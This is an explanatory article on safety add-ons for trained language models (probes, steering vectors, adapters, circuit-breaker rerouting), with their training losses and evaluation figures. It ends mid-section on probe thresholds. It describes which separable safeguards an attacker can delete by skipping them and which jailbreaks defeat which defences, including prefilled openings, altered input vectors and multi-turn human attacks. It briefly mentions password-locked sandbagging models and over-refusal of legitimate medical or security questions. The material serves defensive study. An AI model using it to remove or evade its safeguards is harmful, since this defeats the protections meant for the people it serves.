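# Safety modules added to already-trained AI models: how they work, how they compare with retraining, and whether they can be removed

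## What is a safety add-on, and where does it attach to a trained model?

A safety add-on is a component or small learned update that a developer attaches to an already-trained AI model to prevent harmful output. Most of these models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Some add-ons monitor the numbers a model computes internally and halt the model when those numbers match a pattern linked to harmful output. Others change those numbers or make a small change to the model itself. An ordinary content filter, by contrast, examines only the text that goes in and comes out. In retraining, the developer changes much more of the model to make it safer.

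Where a safety add-on attaches to a model largely determines who can see it and who can remove it.

### One request through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Suppose a user types "How do I pick a lock?" Software splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks each one up in a table with a row of numbers for every token in the model's vocabulary. This row is the token's starting vector. In the largest version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, each row holds 12,288 numbers.

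What follows is a long series of additions. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe it in terms of a "residual stream": the model keeps one running vector for each position in the text, and each layer reads that vector and adds something to it. A layer has two parts. The attention part reads the vectors at the current and earlier positions, calculates how much weight to give each, and adds a mixture of them to the current vector. This is how the vector at "lock" comes to carry information about "pick". The feed-forward part then takes the updated vector alone, multiplies it by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the whole step as a sum:

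new vector = old vector + attention's contribution + feed-forward contribution

After the last layer, a matrix converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next token. A 300-token reply therefore takes 300 passes through the model, and a safeguard inside the model can act during each one.

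The running vector also makes add-ons easy to attach. A component that reads this vector halfway through the model receives the combined output of all the earlier layers, and anything it adds there reaches all the later layers.

Weights are the numbers that training sets, and they stay the same for every request. Activations are the numbers the model computes while it processes a particular text; the running vector is the main example. The computation graph is the ordered set of operations that turns the input into the output, including the operations of any add-on. A file of weights does nothing until a program carries out these operations, and whoever runs the program chooses which operations it performs.

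### Why developers want more than refusal training

A model that has only learned to predict text often complies with harmful requests. Qi, Panda and colleagues gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, and got harmful answers to 68.6% of them (*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, 2024). The model's chat version gave none. The difference comes from refusal training, in which developers fine-tune the model on examples of good replies, and on human judgements of which replies are better, until it declines such requests.

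Much of this training's effect turned out to be on the opening words of a reply. The chat model began its replies to the harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. When Qi and colleagues made the untrained version begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Conversely, when a reply already contained the first tokens of a harmful answer, the refusal-trained models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) gathers further evidence of this pattern, including a finding that the first refusal word typically falls within the first 20 tokens.

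These experiments used small, older models, and Qi and colleagues made the refusals deeper by training on replies that start harmfully and then change to a refusal, so the results do not show that refusal training must stay shallow. However, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that almost all developers of leading models train against known attacks, but attackers consistently develop new ones that work. The report treats safeguards in the model's parameters as a first line of defence and monitoring during use as a second, and there are add-ons of both kinds.

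A second safety layer helps most when it fails on different requests from the first. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) offers some evidence that internal monitoring does this. The paper compares a small classifier trained on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, with external classifiers, which are separate models that read the conversation. Errors were more independent between the internal classifier and an external one than between two external ones, and combining the two types improved robustness and reduced the compute needed.

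### Four kinds of add-on

A probe is a small classifier that reads activations and scores them for a property such as harmfulness. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), Zou, Phan and colleagues attached a probe to the 16th layer of a Mistral model. It scored every token of the reply, and if any score crossed the threshold, the program stopped and substituted a refusal message. The Claude Sonnet 4 probe reads activations from all the layers at once. Neither probe alters the running vector.

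A steering vector is a fixed direction that a program scales by a chosen coefficient and adds to the output of one or more of the model's layers. Zou and colleagues point out that adding or subtracting directions connected with refusal makes a model more or less likely to refuse, so attackers can use the technique as well as defenders.

An adapter attaches to a model's weight matrices. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the most common kind, the LoRA adapter, to reduce the resources needed to specialise large models. The original matrix stays frozen, and training adjusts only two thin matrices, whose product is added to it. For GPT-3, this cut the storage needed for each specialised version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A safety adapter works the same way but is trained to make the model refuse requests or give harmless answers.

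Unlike the names of the other add-ons, "representation rerouting" describes a training goal rather than a place of attachment. Zou and colleagues trained a model so that its activations on harmful output no longer resembled the original ones, while its activations on harmless text stayed close to the originals. They called methods of this family circuit breakers because the harmful reply breaks off or turns to nonsense. The resulting add-on is a set of LoRA adapters. For the Mistral model and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they placed adapters in every linear layer from 0 to 20 and applied the rerouting objective at layers 10 and 20. Training took 20 minutes on a single graphics processor.

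### Separable and absorbed modules

A separable module stays a distinct part of the computation graph, so someone can switch it off without changing the model's own weights. An absorbed module is one whose learned change the developer has merged into those weights.

Probes are always separable from the model, because its matrices cannot hold a rule that halts the program. Steering vectors are usually separable too. A developer could merge a vector of constant strength into a bias term, a fixed set of numbers that some networks add after a multiplication, but Ferrando and colleagues note that recent models such as Llama and OLMo leave out bias terms.

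A developer can keep an adapter separate from the model's original weights or merge it into them, and the same is true of rerouting. If the adapter is separate, the program multiplies the input by the original matrix and by the update, then adds the results. Skipping the second multiplication restores the original model. If the developer merges the adapter, the program stores the sum of the original matrix and the update as a single matrix. Rounding aside, both versions give the same answers to the same prompts, so a test that uses only prompts can't distinguish them. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) notes that the merged model has exactly the same dimensions as the original and needs no extra computation to run.

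Merging a safeguard into the model's weights makes it harder to remove, because there is no longer a separate part to skip. Hu and colleagues recover the original matrix by subtracting the update, but this requires having the update. An attacker without it must change the weights or activations some other way, for instance by further training.

This protection works only if the original model is not available elsewhere. Zou and colleagues applied rerouting to models that anyone could already download, so a person who dislikes the merged version of such a model can use the earlier one. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026), which concerns a defence against tools that strip out refusals, explicitly assumes that the attacker does not have the model as it was before the defence. The attacker may inspect the weights, run any code and edit weights or activations, but does no retraining. *Gradient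 Immunity* (2026) assumes that nobody can remove its safeguard, an extra layer meant to block malicious fine-tuning, with negligible effort. As one way to ensure this, it suggests fusing the layer with neighbouring computation so that deleting it would require reconstruction or retraining, but this proposal does not establish how much effort that would take.

### What an attacker can reach

A prompt-only attacker can only send inputs to a model that someone else runs. A weight-reading attacker also knows the weights, and can use them to compute every activation and work out how small changes to an input would change the output, but the attack must still work on the computation graph as the developer built it. A graph-controlling attacker has the weights and decides which operations run.

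*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) divides attackers somewhat differently. Its first two types, those who see only the model's final output and those who also see its scores for possible tokens, are both prompt-only attackers here. Its third type, the "white-box" attacker, corresponds to the weight-reading attacker. None of the three may alter the model, so a developer's report that a safeguard survived white-box attack may not cover attackers who can.

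The middle level fits someone who studies a downloaded model to find inputs that also work on a similar hosted one, a danger that Bengio and colleagues mention. In other cases it can look artificial, since a person with the weights on their own computer has no reason to leave a safeguard running, but it is still useful as a deliberately hard test for the attacker. Sharma and Khattar (2026), in *A Rank-One Bypass of Fixed Linear Erasure*, examined a fixed layer that hides a chosen concept from simple classifiers in an image model. Their attacker could edit the layers before it but had to leave the erasing layer unchanged, bit for bit, which places the test between the middle level and full control. They observe that an unrestricted attacker could just delete the layer, so a bypass under the restriction is a conservative demonstration of failure.

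Commercial services also blur the levels. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which changes its weights while the provider keeps control of the computation graph. Some have let users write the first words of the model's reply, which matters a good deal if refusals depend mostly on those words.

The table sets out what each attacker can do with an add-on. "Test" means trying inputs against it to learn where it fails.

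| Add-on | Prompt-only attacker | Weight-reading attacker | Graph-controlling attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Cannot see or delete it; can test it by noting which requests it blocks | Can see and test it if the developer released it with the model; cannot delete it | Can see and test a released probe, and delete it by not running it |
| Steering vector | Cannot see or delete it; can test its effect on replies | Can see and test it; cannot delete it | Can see and test it, and delete it by skipping the addition |
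| Adapter kept apart, including rerouting | Cannot see or delete it; can test its effect on replies | Can see and test it; cannot delete it | Can see and test it, and delete it by switching it off |
| Merged adapter, including rerouting | Cannot see or delete it; can test its effect on replies | Can see the combined weights but no distinct part; can test the whole model | Has no part to delete; must use an earlier copy or change the weights or activations |

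The right-hand column applies to every open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published for download. Bengio and colleagues stress that such a release is irreversible, because the developer can issue a better-protected version later but cannot make anyone adopt it.

### How researchers score a safeguard

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues measured it on their 330 instructions, with GPT-4 judging the replies. The rate for Llama-2-7B-Chat was 1.5% (5 instructions) at the start and 87.9% (290) after six small steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples. The rate depends on the list of requests and on the judge. Nasr and colleagues warn that automated judges can be manipulated, and they checked their successful attacks by hand.

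A model that refuses everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so that rate means little without the false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that a safeguard wrongly flags. Zou and colleagues estimated it with 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 11 of them (2.2%) before rerouting and 31 (6.2%) afterwards. They had to count garbled text as refusal because a rerouted model does not always decline in words. A probe's false positive rate is adjustable, since a lower threshold catches more harmful replies but also blocks more harmless ones. *Constitutional Classifiers++* sets its probe's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat traffic.

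The remaining term is "adaptive attack", which means an attack designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces. A static test, by contrast, replays a fixed set of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues ran both against two defences that rearrange or mark up the prompt so that a model will ignore instructions planted in the documents it reads. The static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an automated search that kept revising its attacks against each defence succeeded more than 95% of the time on both. Those defences are not add-ons in the sense used here, but the gap is a reason for caution about any low attack success rate that comes from a static test. Even a strong adaptive test that fails to break a defence does not prove that nobody can break it.

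## How does representation rerouting work, and did its early results hold up?

Zou and colleagues developed representation rerouting as a defence that did not depend on recognising attacks. People can phrase a harmful request in endless ways, but the answers they want have much in common. If training disrupts the activations that lead to such answers, in principle it should not matter which prompt produced them. Later tests have challenged this last claim the most.

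### The circuit breaker set and the retain set

Rerouting needs two sets of text. The circuit breaker set holds examples that should trigger the disruption. To build it, Zou and colleagues had an uncensored language model write short harmful requests and harmful answers in many categories. They removed any examples that closely matched the wording of HarmBench, the benchmark of harmful requests they planned to test on. The retain set holds text that the model should keep processing as before. It consists of ordinary instructional conversations and harmless questions that models tend to refuse because they sound dangerous.

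When a model that already refuses well, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, reads a harmful request, its activations may reflect the coming refusal rather than the production of a harmful answer. Rerouting those activations would then fail to target harmful generation and could damage the model's refusals. The training data therefore included harmful answers with the requests removed. The model then processes harmful text without a request to refuse, much as it does after a jailbreak has succeeded. Adding these examples cut the average success rate across six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%.

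For Llama-3, the retain set also included examples of correct refusals. Leaving them out reduced attack success further, to 0.6%, but lowered the model's score from 8.0 to 7.7 on MT-Bench, which grades conversational answers out of ten.

### The two losses

At each training step, the program runs the same text through the original model, which stays frozen, and through a copy with LoRA adapters. It then compares the two sets of activations. For text from the circuit breaker set, the quantity to minimise is

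rerouting loss = ReLU(cosine similarity of original and new activations)

Cosine similarity measures whether two vectors point the same way: it is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so training has nothing more to gain once the new activations are at right angles to the old ones. For text from the retain set, the quantity is

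retain loss = length of (original activations − new activations)

This is the L2 distance, the ordinary straight-line distance between two points. The total loss is a weighted sum, and the weights change during training:

total = c_s × rerouting loss + c_r × retain loss

c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and c_r = α × t/2T

Here t is the current step, T is the number of steps and α is a constant. For Llama-3, α was 10 and T was 150. The weight on rerouting, which disrupts harmful activations, therefore starts near 10 and falls to 5, while the weight on retention, which protects harmless ones, rises from near 0 to 5.

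Suppose each activation vector had two numbers instead of Llama-3-8B's 4,096, and that on a harmful answer the original vector is (3, 4) and the new one is (4, 3). Multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives 24. Each vector has length 5, so the cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96, and the rerouting loss is high. If training moves the new vector to (4, −3), the products cancel and the loss is zero.

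Suppose that on a harmless sentence the original activations are (1, 2) and the new ones are (1.3, 2.4). The retain loss is the length of the difference, (0.3, 0.4), which is 0.5. At step 75, the rerouting loss has a weight of 7.5 and the retain loss has a weight of 2.5. If the harmful vector is still (4, 3), the total is 7.5 × 0.96 + 2.5 × 0.5 = 8.45, and rerouting accounts for 7.2 of it. At the final step both weights are 5, so the same vectors would give 4.8 + 2.5 = 7.3, with about a third coming from the retain loss.

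The rerouting loss depends only on an activation vector's direction, so (40, −30) and (4, −3) get the same loss. Zou and colleagues noticed that activation vectors often grew much longer when the circuit breaker activated, although the loss does not reward greater length.

When the researchers gave the rerouted Llama-3 a reply that already had a harmful opening, its activations stayed close to the original model's at layer 5 but diverged sharply from layer 10 onwards, as expected from the choice of layers 10 and 20. This happened before the model had generated a single token. When they gave the rerouted Mistral model a disguised version of the same opening, it broke off only after it had begun writing. They report that this is common under attack: the model starts a harmful answer, then produces nonsense before revealing any harmful information.

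The cosine loss was partly an empirical choice. RMU, an earlier method for making models forget hazardous knowledge, pushes activations towards a fixed random direction. On Llama-3, RMU's loss failed to converge, and a variant that used a new random direction at each step left attack success at 9.7%, against 2.5% for the cosine loss. The ranking was less clear on Mistral, where RMU's loss cut attack success to 2.8%, against 7.0% for the cosine loss, but had a lower MT-Bench score (7.1 against 7.5).

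### The results of 2024

The main test used HarmBench requests under ten conditions, ranging from a plain request to direct manipulation of the activations. A classifier labelled the replies, and Zou and colleagues checked the labels by hand. The table gives percentage attack success rates for five of the conditions and the average of all ten.

| Condition | Llama-3-8B, original | Llama-3-8B, rerouted | Mistral-7B, original | Mistral-7B, rerouted |
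|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 12.4 | 1.2 | 57.8 | 4.9 |
| Computed string added to the request (GCG) | 44.5 | 2.5 | 88.7 | 11.2 |
| Another model rewrites the request (PAIR) | 18.7 | 7.5 | 69.5 | 23.3 |
| Reply begins with a compliant opening | 84.9 | 3.3 | 95.0 | 4.9 |
| Altered input vectors | 80.4 | 9.6 | 92.1 | 15.7 |
| Average of ten conditions | 38.1 | 3.8 | 76.7 | 9.8 |

The fourth row is the strongest evidence that rerouting adds something to refusal training, because refusal training often fails when an attacker supplies the opening words of the model's reply. By comparison, a Mistral model with adversarial training averaged 31.7% over the ten conditions.

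The models' ordinary abilities barely changed. Llama-3's MT-Bench score went from 8.05 to 8.00, and its average on six tests of knowledge and reasoning went from 68.8 to 68.3. Mistral's MT-Bench score went from 7.60 to 7.53, and its average on the six tests stayed at 65.4.

Wrongful refusals also seemed to increase only slightly. On harmless WildChat requests, Mistral's refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4%, while Llama-3's rose by more, to 6.2%. Claude 3 Opus, a leading commercial model of the time, refused 20.6% of the same requests.

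In a further experiment, Zou and colleagues divided their harmful examples into six categories, trained a separate model on each and tested every model on all six. Protection was strong within the category a model had trained on and weaker outside it. Training on broad categories, such as harmful and illegal activities, carried over better than training on narrow ones like cybercrime. Rerouting may therefore work however a request is worded, but its protection depends on whether the answer resembles something in the circuit breaker set.

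The researchers also tested rerouting on LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures, and on agents, which act by calling software tools. When they altered the pictures to make LLaVA comply with 133 harmful requests, it complied with 91.0% before rerouting and 14.3% afterwards. A written instruction to refuse harmful requests did not help; with it, the model complied with 96.2%. For agents, they wrote 100 requests for harmful actions, such as emailing someone a fake notice of a lottery win. When the test forced Llama-3 to begin its reply with a tool call, rerouting reduced compliance from 82% to 14%. Llama-3's score on a benchmark of ordinary tool use rose slightly, from 74.8 to 76.0.

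### A stronger attack on the input vectors

The results for attacks that alter input vectors were the first that did not hold up. In this kind of attack, a person bypasses the table that turns tokens into starting vectors and adjusts the vectors directly. No typed prompt can produce the altered vectors, so the attacker has to run the model themselves.

*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) questioned the reported attack success rates of 15.7% for Mistral and 9.6% for Llama-3, because attackers with this much freedom normally succeed every time in other areas of machine learning. The original test was very sensitive to one setting of its search. With a better search, success rose to 57.2% for Mistral and 51.7% for Llama-3, and it reached 100% on both models when 20 replies per request were also examined. Schwinn and Geisler used the same automated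 judge as before and checked a sample of its verdicts by hand. They found one error among 20 replies marked as harmful and three among 20 marked as harmless.

However, the same attack also reached 100% on three models without rerouting, so it does not show that rerouting makes a model weaker. Schwinn and Geisler call the attack unrealistically strong for proprietary models and relevant mostly to open-weight ones.

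There is also some doubt about how much usable text such an attacker gets. In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) ran attacks of this kind on 41 HarmBench requests, with six configurations each. They kept the most harmful reply to each request and scored it with two judges. The attack succeeded against the rerouted Llama-3 on 90.2% of requests according to HarmBench's classifier, and on 29.3% according to StrongREJECT, which grades harmfulness on a scale. Against the undefended model, the success rates were 100% and 90.2% respectively.

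Simko and colleagues attribute the gap to the HarmBench classifier, which tends to score a reply by its first words even if the rest is nonsense. Rerouted models often produce such replies, so the 100% figure may overstate the practical damage, although Schwinn and Geisler found few such errors when they checked by hand. The results from either judge contradict the original claim of strong resistance to this attack, but the evidence still supports the weaker claim that rerouting often spoils the answer the attacker obtains.

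### Attacks through ordinary text

The early results have mostly held up against automated attacks that send a single message. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) describes a model that generates nonsense strings to append to harmful requests. With up to 200 strings per request, the attack succeeded against a rerouted Llama-2-7B-Chat on none of 100 test requests and on 10 of 520 from a larger list. Simko and colleagues tried a stronger relative of GCG on 80 requests. Its success rate fell from 52.5% against the original Llama-3 to 13.8% against the rerouted one as measured by the HarmBench classifier, and from 40.0% to 3.8% as measured by StrongREJECT.

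Attackers who adapt to the defence do far better. Nasr and colleagues, who gave their attackers a large amount of computing power, reached a 100% attack success rate against circuit breakers on HarmBench. They class rerouting with defences that train on known attacks. That classification is questionable, because the circuit breaker training set consists of harmful answers, not jailbreaks. If it is wrong, the result is worse for rerouting, because the method's main advantage was supposed to be that it did not rely on having seen the attack.

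Human testers had already shown that rerouting was also vulnerable to multi-turn conversations. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) gave experienced testers only a chat window and up to 30 minutes per attempt. Up to three testers tried each of 240 HarmBench requests, and an attack counted as a success only if a human reviewer and GPT-4o both accepted it. The testers succeeded on 51.7% of requests against the rerouted Llama-3, while six automated attacks combined succeeded on 8.3%. Successful attempts took 13.9 minutes on average.

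The same testers reached an attack success rate of 70.4% against Cygnet, a closed model that combines rerouting with other controls on activations. Zou and colleagues had reported a rate of 0% for every text attack they tried on it.

Li and colleagues warn against comparing the human and automated figures directly, because people could use several turns and different settings. They also did not test an undefended Llama-3, so their figures do not show how much rerouting helped. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) compared the rerouted Llama-3 with the original in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, using an automated attack that approaches a harmful topic gradually over a conversation. The attack succeeded 54.2% of the time against the rerouted model, only slightly less often than against the original.

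To explain this, they also trained a small classifier on the rerouted model's activations. It distinguished harmful from harmless single-turn replies with an accuracy of 0.999. They then fed harmful replies from five successful conversations back to the model, varying how much of the preceding conversation they included. The more they included, the fewer tokens of the same reply the classifier marked as harmful. In most cases, the sharpest drop came from adding a single earlier exchange.

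The multi-turn results challenge the original argument's central premise, that a harmful answer has much the same internal signature however the attacker obtains it. Identical words had a different signature depending on what came before them. Zou and colleagues said they were concerned with single-turn conversations, so these results do not contradict their measurements. However, the results do show that the claim of generalising to unseen attacks is narrower than it first appeared.

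### The cost to harmless requests

One response to multi-turn attacks is to add harmful multi-turn conversations to the training data. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, retrained circuit breakers on Llama-3 this way, and the success rate of one multi-turn attack fell from 58.5% to 16.5%. But the refusal rate on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, rose from 8% to 36% for Llama-3 and from 4.3% to 55% for Mistral.

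X-Boundary argues that the retrained model does not cleanly separate activations for harmful requests from those for harmless questions on sensitive subjects, such as the health effects of a drug, so training disrupts both. It adds a separation loss that pushes the two groups apart. On Llama-3, this kept attack success at 16.5% and brought refusals on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests, back to 8%. On another set of harmless requests, refusals still rose from 13.7% to 28.7%.

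Counting refusals can also miss the damage altogether. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model answers harmless requests with gibberish. On OR-Bench, their circuit-breaker version of Llama-3 did so 77.1% of the time, and their Mistral version did so 22.1% of the time. By refusal rate, the usual measure, the Llama-3 model appeared more helpful, because its refusals fell by 48.6 percentage points. Its MT-Bench score fell by only 0.18.

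That 77.1% comes from a paper that proposes a rival method, and training details probably affect the result. *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (2025) reports that circuit breakers trained in its own set-up sometimes outperformed the published ones. Still, testers in the study by Li and colleagues complained of the same problem. One wrote that a reply to a general question about what doctors do could turn into gibberish once it mentioned disease, and another wrote that a single garbled reply spoiled the rest of the conversation.

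The claim that rerouting preserves ordinary ability has held up better. Simko and colleagues tested the published Llama-3 model, which scored 63.6 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 63.7 for the original. Both models scored 75.4 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. So rerouting does not affect most tasks, and the 6.2% refusal rate on WildChat may well be right for everyday requests. The unnecessary refusals affect people who ask legitimate questions about medicine, security or drugs, and standard benchmarks contain few such questions.

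### Later variants

Simko and colleagues point out two things that the original losses leave undone. Nothing pushes harmful activations away from harmless ones, and nothing gathers the harmful ones together, so they can end up anywhere at right angles to where they began. Their replacement is a triplet loss, a tool from contrastive learning, which trains a model by comparing distances:

harmful loss = ReLU(distance to the mean of the new harmful activations − distance to the original activation + margin)

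The loss reaches zero once a harmful activation is closer to the new group than to its old position by at least a set margin. A corresponding loss keeps harmless activations near their original positions and away from the harmful group. Another version was trained against a small network that searches for activations that defeat the defence.

On Llama-3, this version cut the success rate of attacks that alter the input vectors to 4.9% as scored by StrongREJECT, compared with 29.3% for the original circuit breakers. The HarmBench classifier still counted 75.6% of the attacks on this version as successful. Training took up to 12 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 20 minutes for the original method.

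Representation bending, or RepBend, replaces the cosine with straight-line distance and also draws harmful activations together. *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* reports that the method cuts attack success by up to 95% with minimal loss of ability. But when Simko and colleagues tested the released Llama-3 version, its GSM8K score had fallen from 75.4 to 49.1.

AnchorRep is based on a different observation, that attacks computed on one model often work on others whose activations have a similar structure. It trains an adapter to make a model's activations on harmful prompts less like those of a second, frozen model. Wertheizer and colleagues tested it on five models with 2,000 attacks computed mostly on other models. At most 1.1% of the transferred attacks succeeded, and the models gave no garbled replies to harmless requests. Some of the other replies to attacks were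 fluent but empty, such as descriptions of invented devices, and the researchers classified these by hand as failed attacks. Attacks that altered the input vectors still succeeded 40–88% of the time on the two largest models.

None of these methods necessarily removes what the model knows. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tested this with models that answered questions well only when given a password. After rerouting, fixed edits to the activations no longer recovered the hidden ability, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of it. But the model still had the ability, which the rerouting adapter disrupted each time the model ran. With the password, accuracy stayed within 0.04 of the original model's, and switching off the adapter restored the earlier state.

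There is least evidence for the systems now most widely used. The tests by Simko and colleagues, Lu and colleagues and Wertheizer and colleagues all used chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than leading models. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before answering, which weakens their safety behaviour, according to *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026). The paper's remedy also trains the internal activations, but it teaches the model to detect risk before reasoning starts instead of rerouting activations. For agents, the main evidence is still the original test with 100 requests on Llama-3-8B, which did not include an attacker who adapts to the defence or works over several turns.

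## How does a probe on the model's activations decide when to step in?

A probe only scores the model's activations, and the program running the model acts on the score. Rerouting, by contrast, changes how the model processes harmful text. Most of the difficulty with probes is in combining the scores of many tokens into one decision and setting a threshold that catches harmful text without stopping many harmless users.

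### From activations to a score

The weighted sum that a linear probe computes has this form:

score of token t = w · x_t + b

The probe gives each token t the score w · x_t + b, where x_t is the token's activation vector, w is a vector of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, with w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A token with activations (3, 1) scores 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, and a token with activations (1, 2) scores 2 − 2 − 1 = −1. With a threshold of zero, the probe flags only the first token. Many probes also put the score through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−score), which turns 4 into 0.98 and −1 into 0.27, so that developers can treat it as a probability.

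To train the probe, a developer runs labelled harmful and harmless texts through the model, records the activations, and adjusts w and b until the harmful texts score higher. The model's weights stay frozen. A small neural network can replace the weighted sum to detect patterns that no single direction captures.

### A comparison with rerouting

Zou and colleagues compared both kinds of probe with rerouting, using the same training text for all three. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the probes read the last layer and halted the reply if any token scored above the threshold. They set the threshold so that the model with a probe refused the same share of harmless WildChat requests as the rerouted model (6.2%). The table gives attack success rates in percent.

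| Attack setting | No add-on | Linear probe | Small neural probe | Rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 12.4 | 6.6 | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 8.3 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Automated attack without access to the weights (TAP-T) | 17.4 | 8.3 | 6.2 | 2.1 |
| Computed string added to the request (GCG) | 44.5 | 11.6 | 9.1 | 2.5 |
| Altered input vectors | 80.4 | 16.8 | 12.2 | 9.6 |
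| Average | 32.6 | 9.0 | 6.8 | 3.1 |

On Mistral, the averages were 80.6% with no add-on, 19.0% with the linear probe, 14.3% with the neural probe and 11.2% with rerouting. The neural probe came slightly closer to rerouting than it did on Llama-3, while the linear probe fell further behind. The neural probe beat rerouting on human-written jailbreaks (5.2% against 6.8%) and on altered input vectors (13.0% against 15.7%).

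The attacker in these tests did not know about the probe or optimise against it. Zou and colleagues call this a weaker setting than the one rerouting faced, and they expect that attacks could easily defeat probes in general. The figures show that a probe catches much of what gets past refusal training, but they probably overstate how well it compares with rerouting.

The false positive rate is also high for a commercial service. Llama-3 already refused 2.2% of the harmless requests, so the probe added about four percentage points, or about 40,000 refusals per million harmless requests.

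### Why most flags are wrong

Because harmful requests are rare, even a good probe can flag mostly harmless ones. Suppose a service handles a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its probe catches 90% of harmful requests with a false positive rate of 1%. The probe flags 90 harmful requests and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only about 0.9% of the 10,089 flags are correct, and a program that refused every flagged request would refuse about 111 harmless requests for each harmful one.

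A stricter threshold can still leave most flags wrong. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the level that *Constitutional Classifiers++* chose for its probe, the probe would still wrongly flag about 1,000 of a million harmless exchanges. Even if it still caught 90 harmful exchanges, only 8% of its flags would be correct.

The usual fix is a cascade, in which the probe passes suspicious exchanges to a second classifier, often a language model instructed to judge the text, which takes more compute to run. Suppose the second classifier correctly flags 95% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Of the 10,089 exchanges that reach it, which are only 1% of the traffic, it flags about 86 harmful ones and 100 harmless ones, so 46% of the final flags are correct.

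That calculation assumes the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes. If the second classifier tends to make mistakes on the same harmless exchanges as the probe, and wrongly flags 10% of those the probe flagged, 1,000 false flags remain and the share of correct flags falls back to 8%. The cascade also cannot catch the ten harmful exchanges that the probe missed. Developers can miss fewer by lowering the probe's threshold, but the second classifier then has to process more exchanges.

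### Setting the threshold

Researchers often summarise a probe's performance by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. AUROC covers every possible threshold, including many that no service could use in practice.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that a probe can have a high AUROC and still miss the cases it is meant to catch. In one test, an AI agent had just read a document with planted instructions, and the probe had to predict whether the agent would carry them out. One probe reached an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions at least once in ten attempts. Two other monitors, with thresholds set for 10% false alarms, raised them in 18.7%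 and 20.0% of the harmless cases. The test was small and covered one model and one attack. On a set of high-stakes requests in the same study, adding activations to a simple text classifier raised detection from 37.8% to 64.2% at a threshold set for 5% false alarms.

Repeated checks cause some of the false alarms. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and a harmless task involves ten independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With twenty checks, it is about 64%. A probe that scores every token of a reply makes hundreds of checks, although the scores of neighbouring tokens are far from independent. A developer can account for repeated checks by recording the highest score in each harmless text and using those maxima to set the threshold.

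It also takes a fair number of harmless texts to set a strict threshold with any confidence. If a threshold really had a false positive rate of 5%, the chance that none of m independent harmless texts crossed it would be 0.95^m, which first drops below 5% when m is 59. Gao gives the general rule:

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

where α is the highest acceptable false positive rate and δ is the acceptable chance of being wrong about it. For a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence, the rule requires about 3,000 texts. One of Gao's four tests had only 23 independent harmless cases for this purpose, too few for even a 10% limit, so the procedure declined to set a threshold at all.

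Even a well-supported threshold can produce a different false positive rate when the text changes. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) set thresholds for four probes to give a 1% false positive rate, then measured rates of 2.5% to 6.8% on test replies from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. In the example of a million exchanges, a 6.8% rate means 68,000 false flags instead of 10,000.

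### A short harmful passage in a long text

A probe produces one score per token, but a program usually needs one decision per text. The simplest method is to average:

text score = (1/n) × sum of the n token scores

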